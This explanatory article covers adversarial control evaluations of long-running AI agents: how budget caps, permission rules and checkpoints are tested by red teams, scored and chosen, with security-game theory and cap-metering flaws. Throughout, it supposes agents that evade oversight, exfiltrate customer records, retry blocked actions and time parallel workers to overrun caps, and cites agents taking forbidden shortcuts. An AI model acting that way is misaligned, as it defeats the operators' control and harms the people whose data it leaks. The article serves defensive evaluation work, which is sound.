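# Adversarial tests of budgets, permissions and checkpoints for AI agents

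## Long-running agents and the limits placed on them

A long-running AI agent is an AI model that works on a task for hours or days with little supervision, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or a payment service. Companies that run such agents usually cap the agent's spending, restrict what it can access, and set points at which a person or a program reviews its work. In an adversarial test, testers deliberately make the agent work against these limits to see whether they still hold. Researchers in AI control, which studies how to use AI models safely even if the models are working against their operators, call such a test a control evaluation.

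For decades, the word "agent" had no settled meaning in software. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Willison (2025) defined an agent as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", after gathering 211 definitions from the public. The loop distinguishes an agent from a chatbot, which answers a question once and leaves a person to decide what to do with the text. An agent's model requests an action, such as running a command, and a surrounding program, the harness, carries it out and returns the result. The model reads the result and requests the next action, until it meets a stopping condition. The earlier steps remain in the model's input as a short-term memory. The full sequence of steps in one run is the agent's trajectory.

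In an invented example, a company assigns an agent the ten-day job of moving its software to a new database. The agent may spend up to $2,000. It has write access to a test database and to one repository (the store that holds the software's code and the history of changes to it), and a person must approve any change before it reaches live customers. The company's main concern is that the agent never copies customer records to an outside address. Copying them there is the forbidden outcome, meaning the specific harm that counts as a failure of the limits if it happens.

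Ten days of such work could easily run to thousands of steps, and the length itself adds risk. If every step carried an independent chance *p* of an unwanted action, the chance of at least one in *n* steps would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, that chance is about 0.1% for a ten-step task and about 39% for a 5,000-step task. Real steps are not independent, and for an agent with a bad goal the formula probably understates the risk. A mistaken assumption on day two affects the work on day six, access that the agent gains early stays available later, and the agent can retry a blocked action in another form. It can also wait for a good moment to act, so *p* is not constant.

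Runs of this length are recent. In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that agents still could not operate autonomously for sustained periods. By July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described work lasting hours, days or even weeks, and said that this persistence gives models more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

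### Budget caps, permissions and checkpoints

A budget cap limits what an agent may consume, measured in money, time, computing power, tool calls or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). In the database example, the cap is $2,000. A permission lets an agent use a given tool, file, account or network destination, such as the write access to the repository. A checkpoint is a point at which a person or program reviews the work and can approve it, pause it or restore an earlier state. In the example, the checkpoint is the approval required before any change reaches live customers.

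Instructors at UT Austin teach agent permissions as two questions, what the agent can touch and when it must ask. These cover permissions and checkpoints, but not how much the agent may use up, which gets less attention. The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a public scale from March 2026 for rating the closed-off environments (sandboxes) in which agents run, treats resource use separately. According to TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by a software vendor's chief executive, the taxonomy has a layer for resource limits that covers whether an agent can exhaust processor time, memory, disk or time, a list that does not include money.

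Permissions and checkpoints often sit in the same settings file. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has three types of permission rule. An allow rule lets the agent use a tool without approval, an ask rule makes the program stop and request a person's approval, and a deny rule blocks the action. The program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot create an exception to a broad deny rule.

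None of the limits in the database example specifically covers customer records, so the agent could send them to an outside address even if every limit worked as the company configured it. Copying a table might cost only a few cents, which would barely count toward the spending cap. The write permissions restrict what the agent may change, but not what it may read or where it may send data. Approval is required for changes that reach live customers, and a copy sent elsewhere changes nothing for them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and security firms, makes the general point that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what people intended, and describes checking this as an open research problem.

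### Limits that software enforces and rules the model is told

The company could impose its $2,000 cap by writing "do not spend more than $2,000" into the agent's instructions, or by having the harness keep a running total and refuse any further charge once the total reaches $2,000. The instruction is one part of the text the model reads and affects spending only by influencing what the model chooses to do, while the harness refuses the charges whatever the model chooses.

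*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) argues that enforcement is possible only at the execution boundary, its term for the line between a model's decision to act and the act itself. Anthropic draws the same distinction for its product Claude Code. The program enforces the permission rules, while instructions in the prompt affect what the model tries to do but not what the program allows.

In two studies, limits on agents worked better when software enforced them than when the prompt only stated them. *AIRGuard* (2026) tested a security policy against attacks from outside. The attacks succeeded 22% of the time at baseline, 17% when the prompt stated the policy, and 4% when a separate program applied it to the agent's actions. *Subjects, Not Authors* cites a wider gap from a study of tool access. Agents made unauthorised tool calls at rates of 48.5% to 68.5% when only the prompt governed access, 4.0%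 to 37.0% when the prompt listed the permitted tools, and 0% when a proxy filtered the list of tools that the agent received. The last result is close to guaranteed by the design, since a model cannot use the proxy to call a tool that the proxy does not offer, and it does not cover other routes to the same result.

The AIRGuard figures concern outsiders trying to mislead an agent. The written rule did little even though the agent had no aim of its own against the policy. Models also sometimes act on a claim after stating that it is forged. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) found 25 cases among 509 logged executions in which a model did both in the same response. This varied by model, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not act on claims they had detected as forged.

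Instructions can, in fairness, have very large effects. *Subjects, Not Authors* itself cites a report in which the production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions that an operator gives a model) could cut a measured propensity to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The figure combines the effects of the harness and the prompt, so it is hard to know how much of the reduction came from the prompt's wording. Even if most of it did, the rate at which a particular model chooses to do harm would still depend on its inclination to follow the prompt. An agent that works against its operators would mostly learn from the same prompt what they are watching for.

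*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) distinguishes the security argument for a guardrail from the argument for a monitor outside the model. A guardrail makes a model less likely to obey a malicious request, so the argument for it rests on a claim about how the model will probably behave. The argument for a monitor rests on a list of the actions that can run, whatever the model requests. Only the second argument holds if the model is assumed to be hostile, so only an enforced limit can be expected to bind an uncooperative agent.

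Even an enforced limit can fail. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets demanding conditions for the reference monitor, the component that permits or rejects each action according to a policy. The monitor must check every relevant action before it runs, with no way around the check. It must also withstand attack, because the paper treats the model as a potential attacker of whatever confines it. The paper compares the monitor to the core of an operating system, which must safely handle any request from a hostile program.

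Products meet these conditions to different degrees, and the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, as TechRadar describes it, grades how strongly a limit binds on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Grade | What stands behind the limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Cooperation: the confined program can ignore the limit |
| 2 | Software that the confined program cannot bypass from inside, though an operator could reconfigure it |
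| 3 | The core of the operating system, with no way to undo the limit once it applies |
| 4 | Absence: the protected resource does not exist inside the sandbox |

The $2,000 limit written into a prompt would be grade 1 at best. A harness that tracks spending might be grade 2, provided that the agent cannot alter the harness. The strongest protection for customer records is grade 4, a sandbox that contains none, which requires the company to fill the test database with made-up data.

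A single product can have limits of several grades. Anthropic warns that a Claude Code rule denying a command covers the form in which the model usually writes that command, and is not a security boundary around the program the command runs. It directs users to sandboxing for file and network restrictions that must hold regardless. Software enforces the command rule, but the rule suits an agent that is not trying to get around it.

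### Why ordinary testing says little about limits

Suppose the company rehearses its migration 200 times, and the agent finishes every time for less than $1,500. The company now knows that $2,000 is enough for the work, but not whether the cap would stop a run that reached it. The sample size for judging the cap is the number of runs that hit it, which is zero, and another 200 rehearsals of the same kind would leave it at zero. Similarly, if the agent never asks to write to the live database, the rehearsals don't test whether the software would refuse the request.

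A cooperative agent sometimes runs into a limit by accident, for example by mistyping a path or misjudging a cost. It typically then reports the block or returns to work it is allowed to do. Even a weak limit may well hold against a single accidental attempt. Exposing the weakness would take further attempts, made with knowledge of why the first one failed, and a cooperative agent has no reason to make them.

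Designers, too, have mostly assumed that agents will cooperate. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed permission systems for agents and found that all but one assume the agent and its provider are benign. Nearly all treat the danger as misbehaviour caused by outside manipulation or the model's own errors. Eleven express their policies with some formal rigour, but none verifies the enforcement. Published ratings provide little verification either. TechRadar notes that nearly every score in the sandbox taxonomy's data came from reading documentation rather than trying the product.

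Ordinary tests are still the right way to measure how much limits reduce an agent's usefulness. In *AIRGuard*, the program that cut successful attacks to 4% also lowered the agent's utility score from 86% to 75% and blocked some actions it should have allowed. A company needs to know this before it deploys a limit, but it can't use the same tests to determine how strong the limit is.

### Capable and motivated

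Security engineers have long described adversaries by more than one property. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) defined a high-grade threat as a dedicated and resourceful adversary "capable of and motivated to" organise an attack on an industrial scale, and held that nobody can build a system guaranteed to be invulnerable to one. *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?*, by Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart of MITRE, a US research organisation, rates capability, intent and targeting separately because many adversaries score high on one and low on another. NIST, the US standards agency, defines an advanced persistent threat in its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* as an adversary with expertise, resources and determination that pursues its objectives repeatedly over a long period and adapts to the defender's resistance. A ten-day run would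 give an agent time to make repeated attempts and adapt in the same way.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly separates capabilities that could undermine human control from propensities, meaning how often and why AI systems use those capabilities. Bengio and colleagues add a third factor, a deployment environment that gives the system access and opportunity. Budget caps, permissions and checkpoints act on this environment and leave the agent's capabilities and propensities unchanged.

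An agent is capable if it can find and carry out a sequence of steps that reaches a forbidden outcome while the limits are in force. It is motivated if it chooses such steps when it has the chance, and keeps choosing them after being blocked. Motivation here describes conduct and implies nothing about whether or what the agent feels. Its origin makes little difference to the limits. An outsider may have planted the aim, training may have produced it by accident, or the agent may have found a forbidden shortcut to a legitimate goal, as agents in an OpenAI evaluation seem to have done in 2026. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls for the same enforcement in every case.

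Motivation and capability have to be distinguished because an agent that lacks either one produces a clean record. One migration agent might be able to get the customer records out but never try. Another might try from the first day and fail at the first obstacle because it is not very capable. In both cases the records stay where they are and the limits look sound, though a more capable agent with the second one's aim might have got the records out within the week. In an adversarial test, the testers supply the motivation by telling the agent to get the records out, then set it to the same ten-day job with the same cap, permissions and approval in force. They cannot supply capability by instruction, so they have to find it in the models available to them.

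## How an adversarial test is set up and scored

Two teams carry out an adversarial test. The blue team designs and operates the limits, and the red team tries to bring about the forbidden outcome while those limits are in force. The red team works mostly through a test agent, which it has deliberately made to misbehave. In the database example, the blue team would be the engineers who set the $2,000 cap, the permissions and the approval rule.

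This method took its present form in AI control research, starting with work by Greenblatt and colleagues in 2023. Researchers have since applied it to multi-step agent tasks, testing limits such as trusted monitoring and resampling. In trusted monitoring, a weaker model reviews the agent's actions. The operators believe this model is not working against them, but they could be wrong. Resampling means asking the agent for the same step more than once and using the answers to decide what may run. It takes extra computing power and helps only if harmful answers tend to differ from ordinary ones. A program can operate both checkpoints without a person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists oversight of stronger models by people and weaker trusted models as an open research problem, and notes that the alignment of the overseeing models is unverified.

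### The steps in order

Testers start by writing down the forbidden outcome precisely enough that two people reading the same log would agree on whether it occurred. For example, "at least one customer record, in any encoding, reaches an address outside the company's list before the run ends" is better than "the agent leaks customer data," which is too loose. The more precise definition still excludes records that leave a month later, so the company should decide before it sees any results whether to count those.

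It also helps to score different harms separately. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests in which outsiders try to take over an agent by placing instructions in the data it reads. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across five malicious tasks, but success rates varied widely among the tasks. One task was sending a harmless email, and another was stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average is therefore a poor guide to the chance of the outcome a company fears most.

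The blue team then finalizes the limits and records them in full, including how the harness counts spending, the permission rules, any monitor's settings and the instructions for human reviewers. Nobody changes any of this until the round of testing ends, because a result applies only to the version tested, and even a small edit to a permission file can make it out of date.

Testers then need to choose legitimate tasks that give the agent the same access as its real work. If the real migration involves customer tables but the test tasks involve only product listings, the agent has no customer data to steal, and a clean result reflects the choice of tasks. Testers can fill the customer tables with invented people so that a leak harms nobody and the records are easy to recognise elsewhere. They should also hold some tasks back for measuring the attacks. In the CAISI tests, the red team developed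 its attacks on one random set of tasks and measured them on another, which guards against attacks that work only because of a quirk in the first set.

The red team now studies the limits and builds its test agent. The test depends heavily on how much the blue team reveals. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes an unusually open arrangement with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was testing safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, its internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off selected protections so that the testers could examine the remaining parts separately. These tests concerned people misusing a model rather than an agent with its own bad aim, but the same kind of access would help a red team test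 against either threat. UK AISI now has a Control Red Team, which in July 2026 described early lessons from attacking AI developers' internal monitors.

The testers then run the test agent on the tasks with every limit switched on. The agent must also do the legitimate work, because abandoning it would soon attract attention. The testers repeat each run because the same model with the same instructions can take different steps. When CAISI tried each of its five attacks 25 times instead of once, average success rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had the same independent 57% chance on each try, each would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in 25 tries. The 80% figure suggests that some attacks keep failing however often an attacker repeats them, while others succeed after a few tries.

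An honest agent, normally the same model without the added aim, does the same tasks under the same limits. These runs show how much legitimate work still gets done and how often the limits interrupt an honest agent. They also reveal a kind of mistake that the adversarial runs can miss. A 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, excerpted in *Principles*, a set of lecture slides on computer security (Levchenko, 2017), explains why. An error in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which users notice quickly, while an error in a mechanism that excludes access tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

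Finally, the testers compute two scores. The safety score is the share of runs that ended in the forbidden outcome when the test agent used its most successful strategy. The usefulness score is the share of legitimate tasks that the honest agent completed. For grading agents in general, the Singapore Consensus reports advice from Anthropic to use deterministic checks where possible, a model as grader where necessary, and people where a result needs more validation. A fixed rule can check whether an invented customer's details reached an outside address. The test agent's own account of what it achieved is poor evidence because it can include successes that did not happen.

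Testing long tasks this way is expensive. If a ten-day migration costs about $1,500, then 200 adversarial runs and 200 honest ones would cost $600,000 and take 4,000 days of agent time. Testers could save money and time by shortening the tasks, but a two-hour task can't include an attack in which the agent waits until day eight to act.

### Why the limits come first and the attacker second

The order of moves comes from the theory of security games, in which a defender with limited resources protects several targets and an attacker chooses which to attack. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) analyses the usual version, called a Stackelberg game. The defender first commits to a strategy, typically one with some randomness, then the attacker observes the strategy and picks the best reply. Los Angeles International Airport has used software based on this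 model to place road checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals have used it to assign marshals to flights.

In these games, the attacker's expected payoff from target *i* is *cᵢU*(covered) + (1 − *cᵢ*)*U*(uncovered), where *cᵢ* is the probability that the defender is covering the target and the two *U* terms are the attacker's payoffs in each case. An attacker who knows the *cᵢ* chooses the target with the highest expected payoff.

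An invented example shows what goes wrong if the attacker doesn't know the defences. Suppose records can leave a company's network by email or file upload, and a reviewer can inspect one of these routes each day, stopping any records sent that way. The reviewer could always inspect email, or could toss a coin each morning to choose. A test agent that knows nothing about the reviewer and picks a route at random for its one attempt will succeed half the time under either policy, so the two policies would get the same score. A test agent that knows the policy would reveal that always inspecting email is worthless, because it would upload the records instead and succeed every time. Against the coin toss, it would still succeed only half the time.

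In the CAISI experiments, the agent ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model resisted known attacks fairly well, and the strongest of them succeeded 11% of the time. The testers then worked with UK AISI to develop new attacks for the same model, and the strongest of these succeeded 81% of the time. That model is long out of date, so the figures don't apply to current ones, but the gap illustrates how far a test with old attacks can understate a weakness.

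Committing first can also help the defender. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) explains that a defender who moves at the same time as the attacker can only play a best response, while one who commits first can play something else and lead the attacker to a choice that suits the defender better. Similarly, a real agent that sees a strong limit might do its assigned task instead of attacking. An adversarial test leaves out this deterrence because the red team has told its agent to attack regardless of its chance of success.

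Real attackers may know less than the theory assumes. Korzhyk and colleagues note that surveillance can be costly and that some security measures, such as undercover officers, are hard to observe. They prove that, under a condition on how the defender can deploy resources, the best strategy against an attacker who watches is also a best response to one who doesn't. In such games the defender loses nothing by preparing for the better-informed attacker. The result doesn't always hold when the attacker can hit several targets at once, and it failed fairly often in their simulations of that case.

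A long-running agent looks more like the attacker with several targets, since it may try many routes in ten days. The response to a failed attempt therefore matters a lot. With the reviewer who uses a coin, the agent's overall chance of success stays at one half if the company stops the agent the first time it catches records leaving. If the company only blocks the attempt and lets the run continue, three attempts on three days give the agent a 7 in 8 chance of succeeding at least once.

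Security engineers had a related rule long before these games. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs required that a military cipher remain safe even if it fell into enemy hands. Saltzer and Schroeder applied the same rule to computer systems and called it open design. A mechanism should rely on specific keys or passwords, which are easier to protect than the attackers' ignorance of its design. They also thought it unrealistic to keep the design of any widely distributed system secret. The coin fits this rule because the agent may know that the reviewer tosses it, as long as the agent can't see the result.

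The rule seems to apply fairly strongly to agents. A model's training data may include the documentation of a popular agent product, and an agent that works inside a set of limits for ten days learns a lot about them from what they block. If the limits hold only because the test agent didn't know about them, the company is relying on its real agent not knowing about them either.

Saltzer and Schroeder report that people used to military security often accepted open design only in part. They held that a mechanism should work without secrecy but that its designers should keep it secret anyway, because secrecy makes breaking in harder and especially raises the risk of detection. The work with UK AISI gives this view some support. According to OpenAI, the institute had help that real attackers would lack, including a suspension of account bans. Towards the end, finding an attack that worked across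 the full system took sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings, so a real attacker would probably have been banned while still practising. Secrecy can therefore be a useful extra layer, but if a test relies on it, the result depends partly on what the agent doesn't know about the limits, and the agent may later find out.

The limits are fixed before testing, but the blue team can still improve them later. From May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, UK AISI repeatedly probed OpenAI's prototype safeguards and OpenAI strengthened them, with meetings about once a week. This produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Each repair, however, creates a new set of limits that nobody has attacked yet. If the blue team repairs the last weakness on Friday and the company starts the agent on Monday, the agent runs under limits that the red team hasn't tested, so the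 red team needs to test again after the final repair.

### Ways to obtain a test agent

The easiest way for a red team to obtain a test agent is to write the forbidden aim into a model's prompt, usually with a description of the limits, and leave the planning to the model. Many models have learned to refuse such requests, or may pursue them with little effort. A refusal looks the same as a limit that held, so testers have to read the trajectories and set such runs aside. OpenAI dealt with a version of this problem by giving UK AISI "helpful-only" model variants with certain guardrails removed. Even a model that complies may overlook strategies it could carry out if someone suggested them. Instructing a model also doesn't measure how often it would choose the forbidden aim by itself.

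The red team can instead train a model to reach the forbidden outcome, rewarding it each time it gets past the limits. Training can find strategies that people haven't thought of and make the model better at carrying them out. It also costs more, and it may stall if the model never succeeds early on, because there is nothing to reward even if a way through exists. The model may also learn quirks of the test environment that the real one lacks. This method doesn't measure strategies too rare for training to find, or how a model would behave if it had acquired the same aim in another way.

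People can also write the strategies and have the agent carry them out. This separates planning from execution and lets the test include plans that the model couldn't have devised. The results are also easier to interpret, because the testers know what the agent was trying to do at each point. But a written plan can't foresee every obstacle in a run of thousands of steps, and an agent that follows it closely may give up where one with more freedom would improvise. The test also covers only the strategies that its writers could think of in the time they had.

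A thorough red team would use all of these and report the most successful strategy. The strategies can also build on each other. For example, people can read an instructed agent's trajectories, notice a promising idea that it dropped, and use it to write a better plan. Even then, the test agent may not be as capable as the agent the company eventually runs.

### The aim as a formula

What the company wants from the exercise fits in one line. Let *c* stand for a set of limits, *U*(*c*) for the usefulness of an agent under those limits, *a* for an attack strategy, and *A* for all the strategies available to the agent. The company wants to

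choose *c* to maximise *U*(*c*), subject to max over *a* in *A* of *P*(forbidden outcome | *c*, *a*) ≤ ε.

The vertical bar means "given", so *P* is the probability of the forbidden outcome given those limits and that strategy. The tolerance ε is the highest value of *P* the company will accept. A strategy covers the whole run, including when to wait and what to do after a block. Because the maximum over *a* comes after the choice of *c*, the attacker can fit its strategy to the limits, as in the security games. The formula is more pessimistic than those games in one respect, because it assumes an attacker that wants exactly what the company fears, so the company doesn't have to guess the agent's actual goals.

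The probability is conditional on an attack, so a value of 3% doesn't mean that 3% of ordinary runs will end in a leak, since most agents may never try to leak anything. The formula also doesn't specify what ε should be. The Singapore Consensus says that criteria for releasing an agent should depend on its autonomy, the sensitivity of its domain and the scope of its capabilities, which would suggest a smaller ε for customer records than for a list of office supplies.

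### Why a failure proves more than a pass

A red team can try only a small subset of the strategies in *A*, and the highest success probability in that subset can't exceed the highest in *A*. Suppose the red team tries three strategies against one set of limits, and they succeed in 0%, 1% and 3% of runs. The reported worst case is 3%, but an untried strategy might succeed 20% of the time, and nothing in the data would show it. The true success rate of the best strategy tried is therefore a lower bound on the true worst case. The reported figure is only an estimate of that bound, because 3 successes in 100 runs could come from a strategy whose true rate is somewhat higher or lower than 3%.

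A single forbidden outcome shows that there is a way through the limits, however many later runs are clean, though it may take more runs to establish whether the rate is above ε. But a pass would have to support a claim about every strategy, including untried ones. Saltzer and Schroeder traced the difficulty of building secure systems to the same source, the "negative quality" of a requirement to prevent all unauthorised actions. They reported that penetration exercises had succeeded against all of the many general-purpose systems tested, including some designed with security as an important goal.

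Agents that pass a test tend to fail it when attackers put in more effort. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. They found at least one successful attack against every model. A small team that made a few hundred attempts might well have passed some of the models. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, so it was possible to rank them even though all 13 had failed.

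A red team can also stop too soon and mistake exploitable weaknesses for harmless ones. While testing OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025, CAISI found two weaknesses but at first thought other protections would keep attackers from exploiting them. On further analysis, it combined them with a different kind of attack, and OpenAI reports that the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

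Failures also need interpretation, because a red team with inside information and an exemption from account bans may find a way through that an ordinary attacker would rarely reach. The weakness is real, but its importance depends on who could use it. An agent that runs inside the limits every day is better placed to find such weaknesses than most outsiders, so a company would be unwise to dismiss a failure just because an ordinary attacker would be unlikely to find it.

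A pass is still informative if the report states how hard the red team tried. For example, if four experts with full access to the limits tried 40 strategies over six weeks and never exceeded 1%, that is fairly strong evidence. Running the standard attacks and finding no problems is weak evidence, as the jump from 11% to 81% suggests.

### Choosing between sets of limits

Suppose the company tests three versions of its limits for the migration agent, with these invented results:

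| Limits | Legitimate tasks completed | Forbidden outcome under the best attack found |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 12% |
| Middle | 84% | 3% |
| Tight | 60% | 1% |

With ε at 3%, the loose limits fail the condition. The middle and tight limits both satisfy it, and the formula selects the middle ones because the agent completes more work under them. If ε were 1%, the company would have to use the tight limits and give up another 24 points of usefulness. At 0.5%, none of the three would satisfy the condition, and the company would have to design better limits or not run the agent.

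Moving from the loose limits to the middle ones lowers usefulness by 6 points and harm by 9. Moving from middle to tight lowers usefulness by another 24 points but harm by only 2. A company that dislikes a fixed tolerance could instead count each point of harm as *k* times as bad as a lost point of usefulness. The middle limits are then best for any *k* between about 0.67 and 12, so people who disagree a good deal about the weight could still agree on the choice. For harms that a company could never repair, *k* might be far above 12, and a fixed tolerance is probably more natural.

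The figures can also be used to check the red team's work. If the tight limits only remove options, every sequence of steps that works under them is also available under the loose ones, so the true worst case can't be lower under the loose limits. If the red team had measured 1% for the loose limits and 3% for the tight ones, and the gap was larger than chance would explain, it would have missed something under the loose limits. It would then need to try the strategies that worked best under the tight limits under the loose ones too. The check can fail when the limits rely on human review, because a reviewer who has to approve ten times as many requests under the tight limits may read each one less carefully.

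The middle limits are a less secure choice than the table suggests. Their measured rate of 3% equals the tolerance and estimates only a lower bound, so a slightly better attack strategy would disqualify them. Choosing among several candidates adds to the problem, since limits can look good merely because the red team attacked them poorly that week. The company could require a measured rate well below ε, say 1% for a tolerance of 3%, and so accept the tight limits and their 60%. Or it could have the red team spend two more weeks attacking only the middle limits. If the rate stays at 3%, the company has a better reason to choose them, though still no margin. If it rises to 7%, only the tight limits remain, and the company needs to test them with the same two extra weeks of attacks before relying on their 1%.

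## Budget caps: what a spending limit bounds

A red team that attacks the migration agent's $2,000 cap has to find out whether total spending can exceed $2,000, and how much harm the agent can do within that limit. The agent can stay within the cap and still have enough money to steal the customer records, so a test should score overspending and harm separately.

### How a cap counts

Every cap depends on measuring what the agent uses. *Concordat* (2026), a framework for building agents, measures tokens, tool calls and US dollars. The program that runs the agent counts tokens and tool calls, but it has no list of model prices, so the company's application must supply the dollar charges. Any error in the application's prices makes the dollar cap inaccurate.

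Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, gave a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a budget of $300 for each of 68 open mathematics problems in a benchmark it announced in September 2026. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so Epoch's harness calculated spending with an older model's prices, which were about half as high. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that runs the harness stopped at $300 had actually cost $545 to $572.

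Some developers use a limit on the number of steps as a spending limit. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested step limits in three popular agent frameworks against a cap of about half a cent, and spending reached as much as 1,395% of the cap. The number of steps is a poor measure of cost because a step can involve a short question or a very long document.

A spending cap enforced on the model provider's servers is hard for the agent's code to bypass, but it covers only that provider. The company can add up charges from several providers by metering calls in its own software, but this misses any call that doesn't go through that software.

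Many meters add a charge only after the call returns, so the call that exceeds the cap always goes through. A program can instead reserve the highest plausible cost before each call, refuse the call if the reservation doesn't fit, and return the unused part afterwards. Khan compared the two approaches on an agent stuck in a retry loop with a two-cent cap. Five existing set-ups, three that limited steps and two that counted dollars after each call, overshot in all 30 runs, while a program that reserved first never did. The model settings made those runs nearly identical, so they are closer to one observation than to 30. The program that reserved first also never overshot in a further 160 runs with more varied settings, which are better evidence. For a single agent, a four-line counter that reserved first did as well as Khan's more elaborate program.

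Reservation makes the program somewhat less useful. Khan's default method set aside four to six times what calls actually cost. In one small deployment with a five-cent cap, the program completed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18 with almost a fifth of the money unspent. Reservations can also be too small. Providers bill for the hidden reasoning of some models, and the caller's limit on output length doesn't bound that reasoning. For those models, Khan recommends the provider's own controls as the main cap.

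The company also has to decide what happens when a run reaches its limit. *Concordat* stops the run when any limited amount reaches zero. The system in *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) notifies the model each time it uses another tenth of its allowance, tells it to finish once nine tenths is gone, and submits the latest output if the allowance runs out. Submitting the latest output may be fine for a mathematics answer, but a database migration that stops halfway can leave customer data split between two systems. The company could hold back some money for an orderly shutdown, or let a person approve more, though the cap no longer limits anything if that person always approves.

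Even a cooperative agent is unlikely to stop early by itself. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five frontier agents and found them consistently too optimistic about their remaining budgets. The agents kept spending on tasks that were unlikely to succeed instead of alerting the user.

### Sub-agents and parallel workers

Suppose the migration agent starts 50 workers, and each can commit $20 before the shared meter updates. If all 50 check the meter when it reads just under the $2,000 cap, every check passes and total spending can reach almost $3,000. In general, spending can exceed the cap by as much as the number of workers times the amount each can commit between updates, which here is 50 × $20 = $1,000. Workers would rarely all check at that moment by chance, but an agent that could predict the meter's updates could time the checks deliberately.

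Khan reproduced this on a tiny scale. Three workers shared a cap of 60 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent), and each spent 23. All three checked the meter before any had recorded a charge, so they spent 69 units in all 30 trials. A lock that let only one worker check and reserve at a time ended the overshoot, but then only one of the three could run, because each had to reserve 31 units, more than half the cap.

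The company could instead divide the money in advance. Fifty workers with $40 each can't spend more than $2,000 together, though one that needs $60 will stop even if others have money left. *Concordat* does this whenever one agent hands work to another, subtracting the second agent's allowance from the first's. An early version accepted negative allowances, so the first agent could increase its own budget by assigning one. That version also ignored an exhausted dollar budget. The developers have fixed both errors.

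Khan collected 63 confirmed reports of accidental overruns from public issue trackers. The largest loss was about $2,150, and he found no case where someone caught the problem before it cost a user money. Because he searched for failures, the collection can't show how often they happen, and none of the reports involves an agent that was trying to overspend.

### What a cap buys in safety

The formula for long runs, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also gives the chance that an agent gets past the limits at least once in *n* attempts, where *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds. If *p* is 0.1%, the chance is about 63% over 1,000 attempts and about 9.5% over 100. A budget cap limits *n*. At $2 per attempt, a $2,000 budget pays for 1,000 attempts and a $200 budget pays for 100. An agent as persistent as the long-horizon models OpenAI has described might well make every attempt its budget allows.

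The migration agent can't spend its whole budget on attacks, because its legitimate work costs about $1,500. That leaves $500 for 250 attempts, which together have a 22% chance of success. Lowering the cap to $1,600 leaves 50 attempts and a chance of about 5%. The company should therefore try to reduce the gap between the cap and the cost of legitimate work. This is easy when that cost is predictable, but if a legitimate migration sometimes costs $1,800, the lower cap will stop some runs before they finish.

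A tolerance of 3% allows the agent at most 30 attempts, or $60 of spare money. Few companies could forecast the cost of a ten-day job to within $60, so a cap is unlikely to meet the tolerance unless it is combined with other limits.

### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that the agent is as likely to succeed on its tenth attempt as on its first. A more general version is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), where each *p* is the chance of success on that attempt given that all earlier ones failed. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) proposes estimating risk this way, with the budget as the agent's exposure, much as a medical study counts years of smoking. It also recommends tracking other events that can end a run, such as someone catching the agent, because they prevent further attempts.

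An agent is more likely to succeed on later attempts if it learns from earlier ones. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Repeated submission raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 when they did not. The feedback made no significant difference to eventual success on three of the five benchmarks in that comparison. An agent that probes its limits usually gets this kind of feedback automatically, because it can see that an action was refused and often why.

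Agents can also keep partial progress. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) considers a task with *k* stages, each with the same small chance *p* per attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, its chance of finishing within *B* attempts is roughly *Bp*ᵏ. If it keeps each completed stage, the chance is roughly (*Bp*)ᵏ/*k*!. With two stages, *p* = 0.1% and 100 attempts, the chances are 0.01% and 0.5%, a fiftyfold difference. In one of the paper's examples, the same clean test record was enough to meet a risk target for up to 169 attempts when failures erased all progress, but for only 10 when they erased none. The migration agent is probably closer to the second case, since it keeps most of what it finds.

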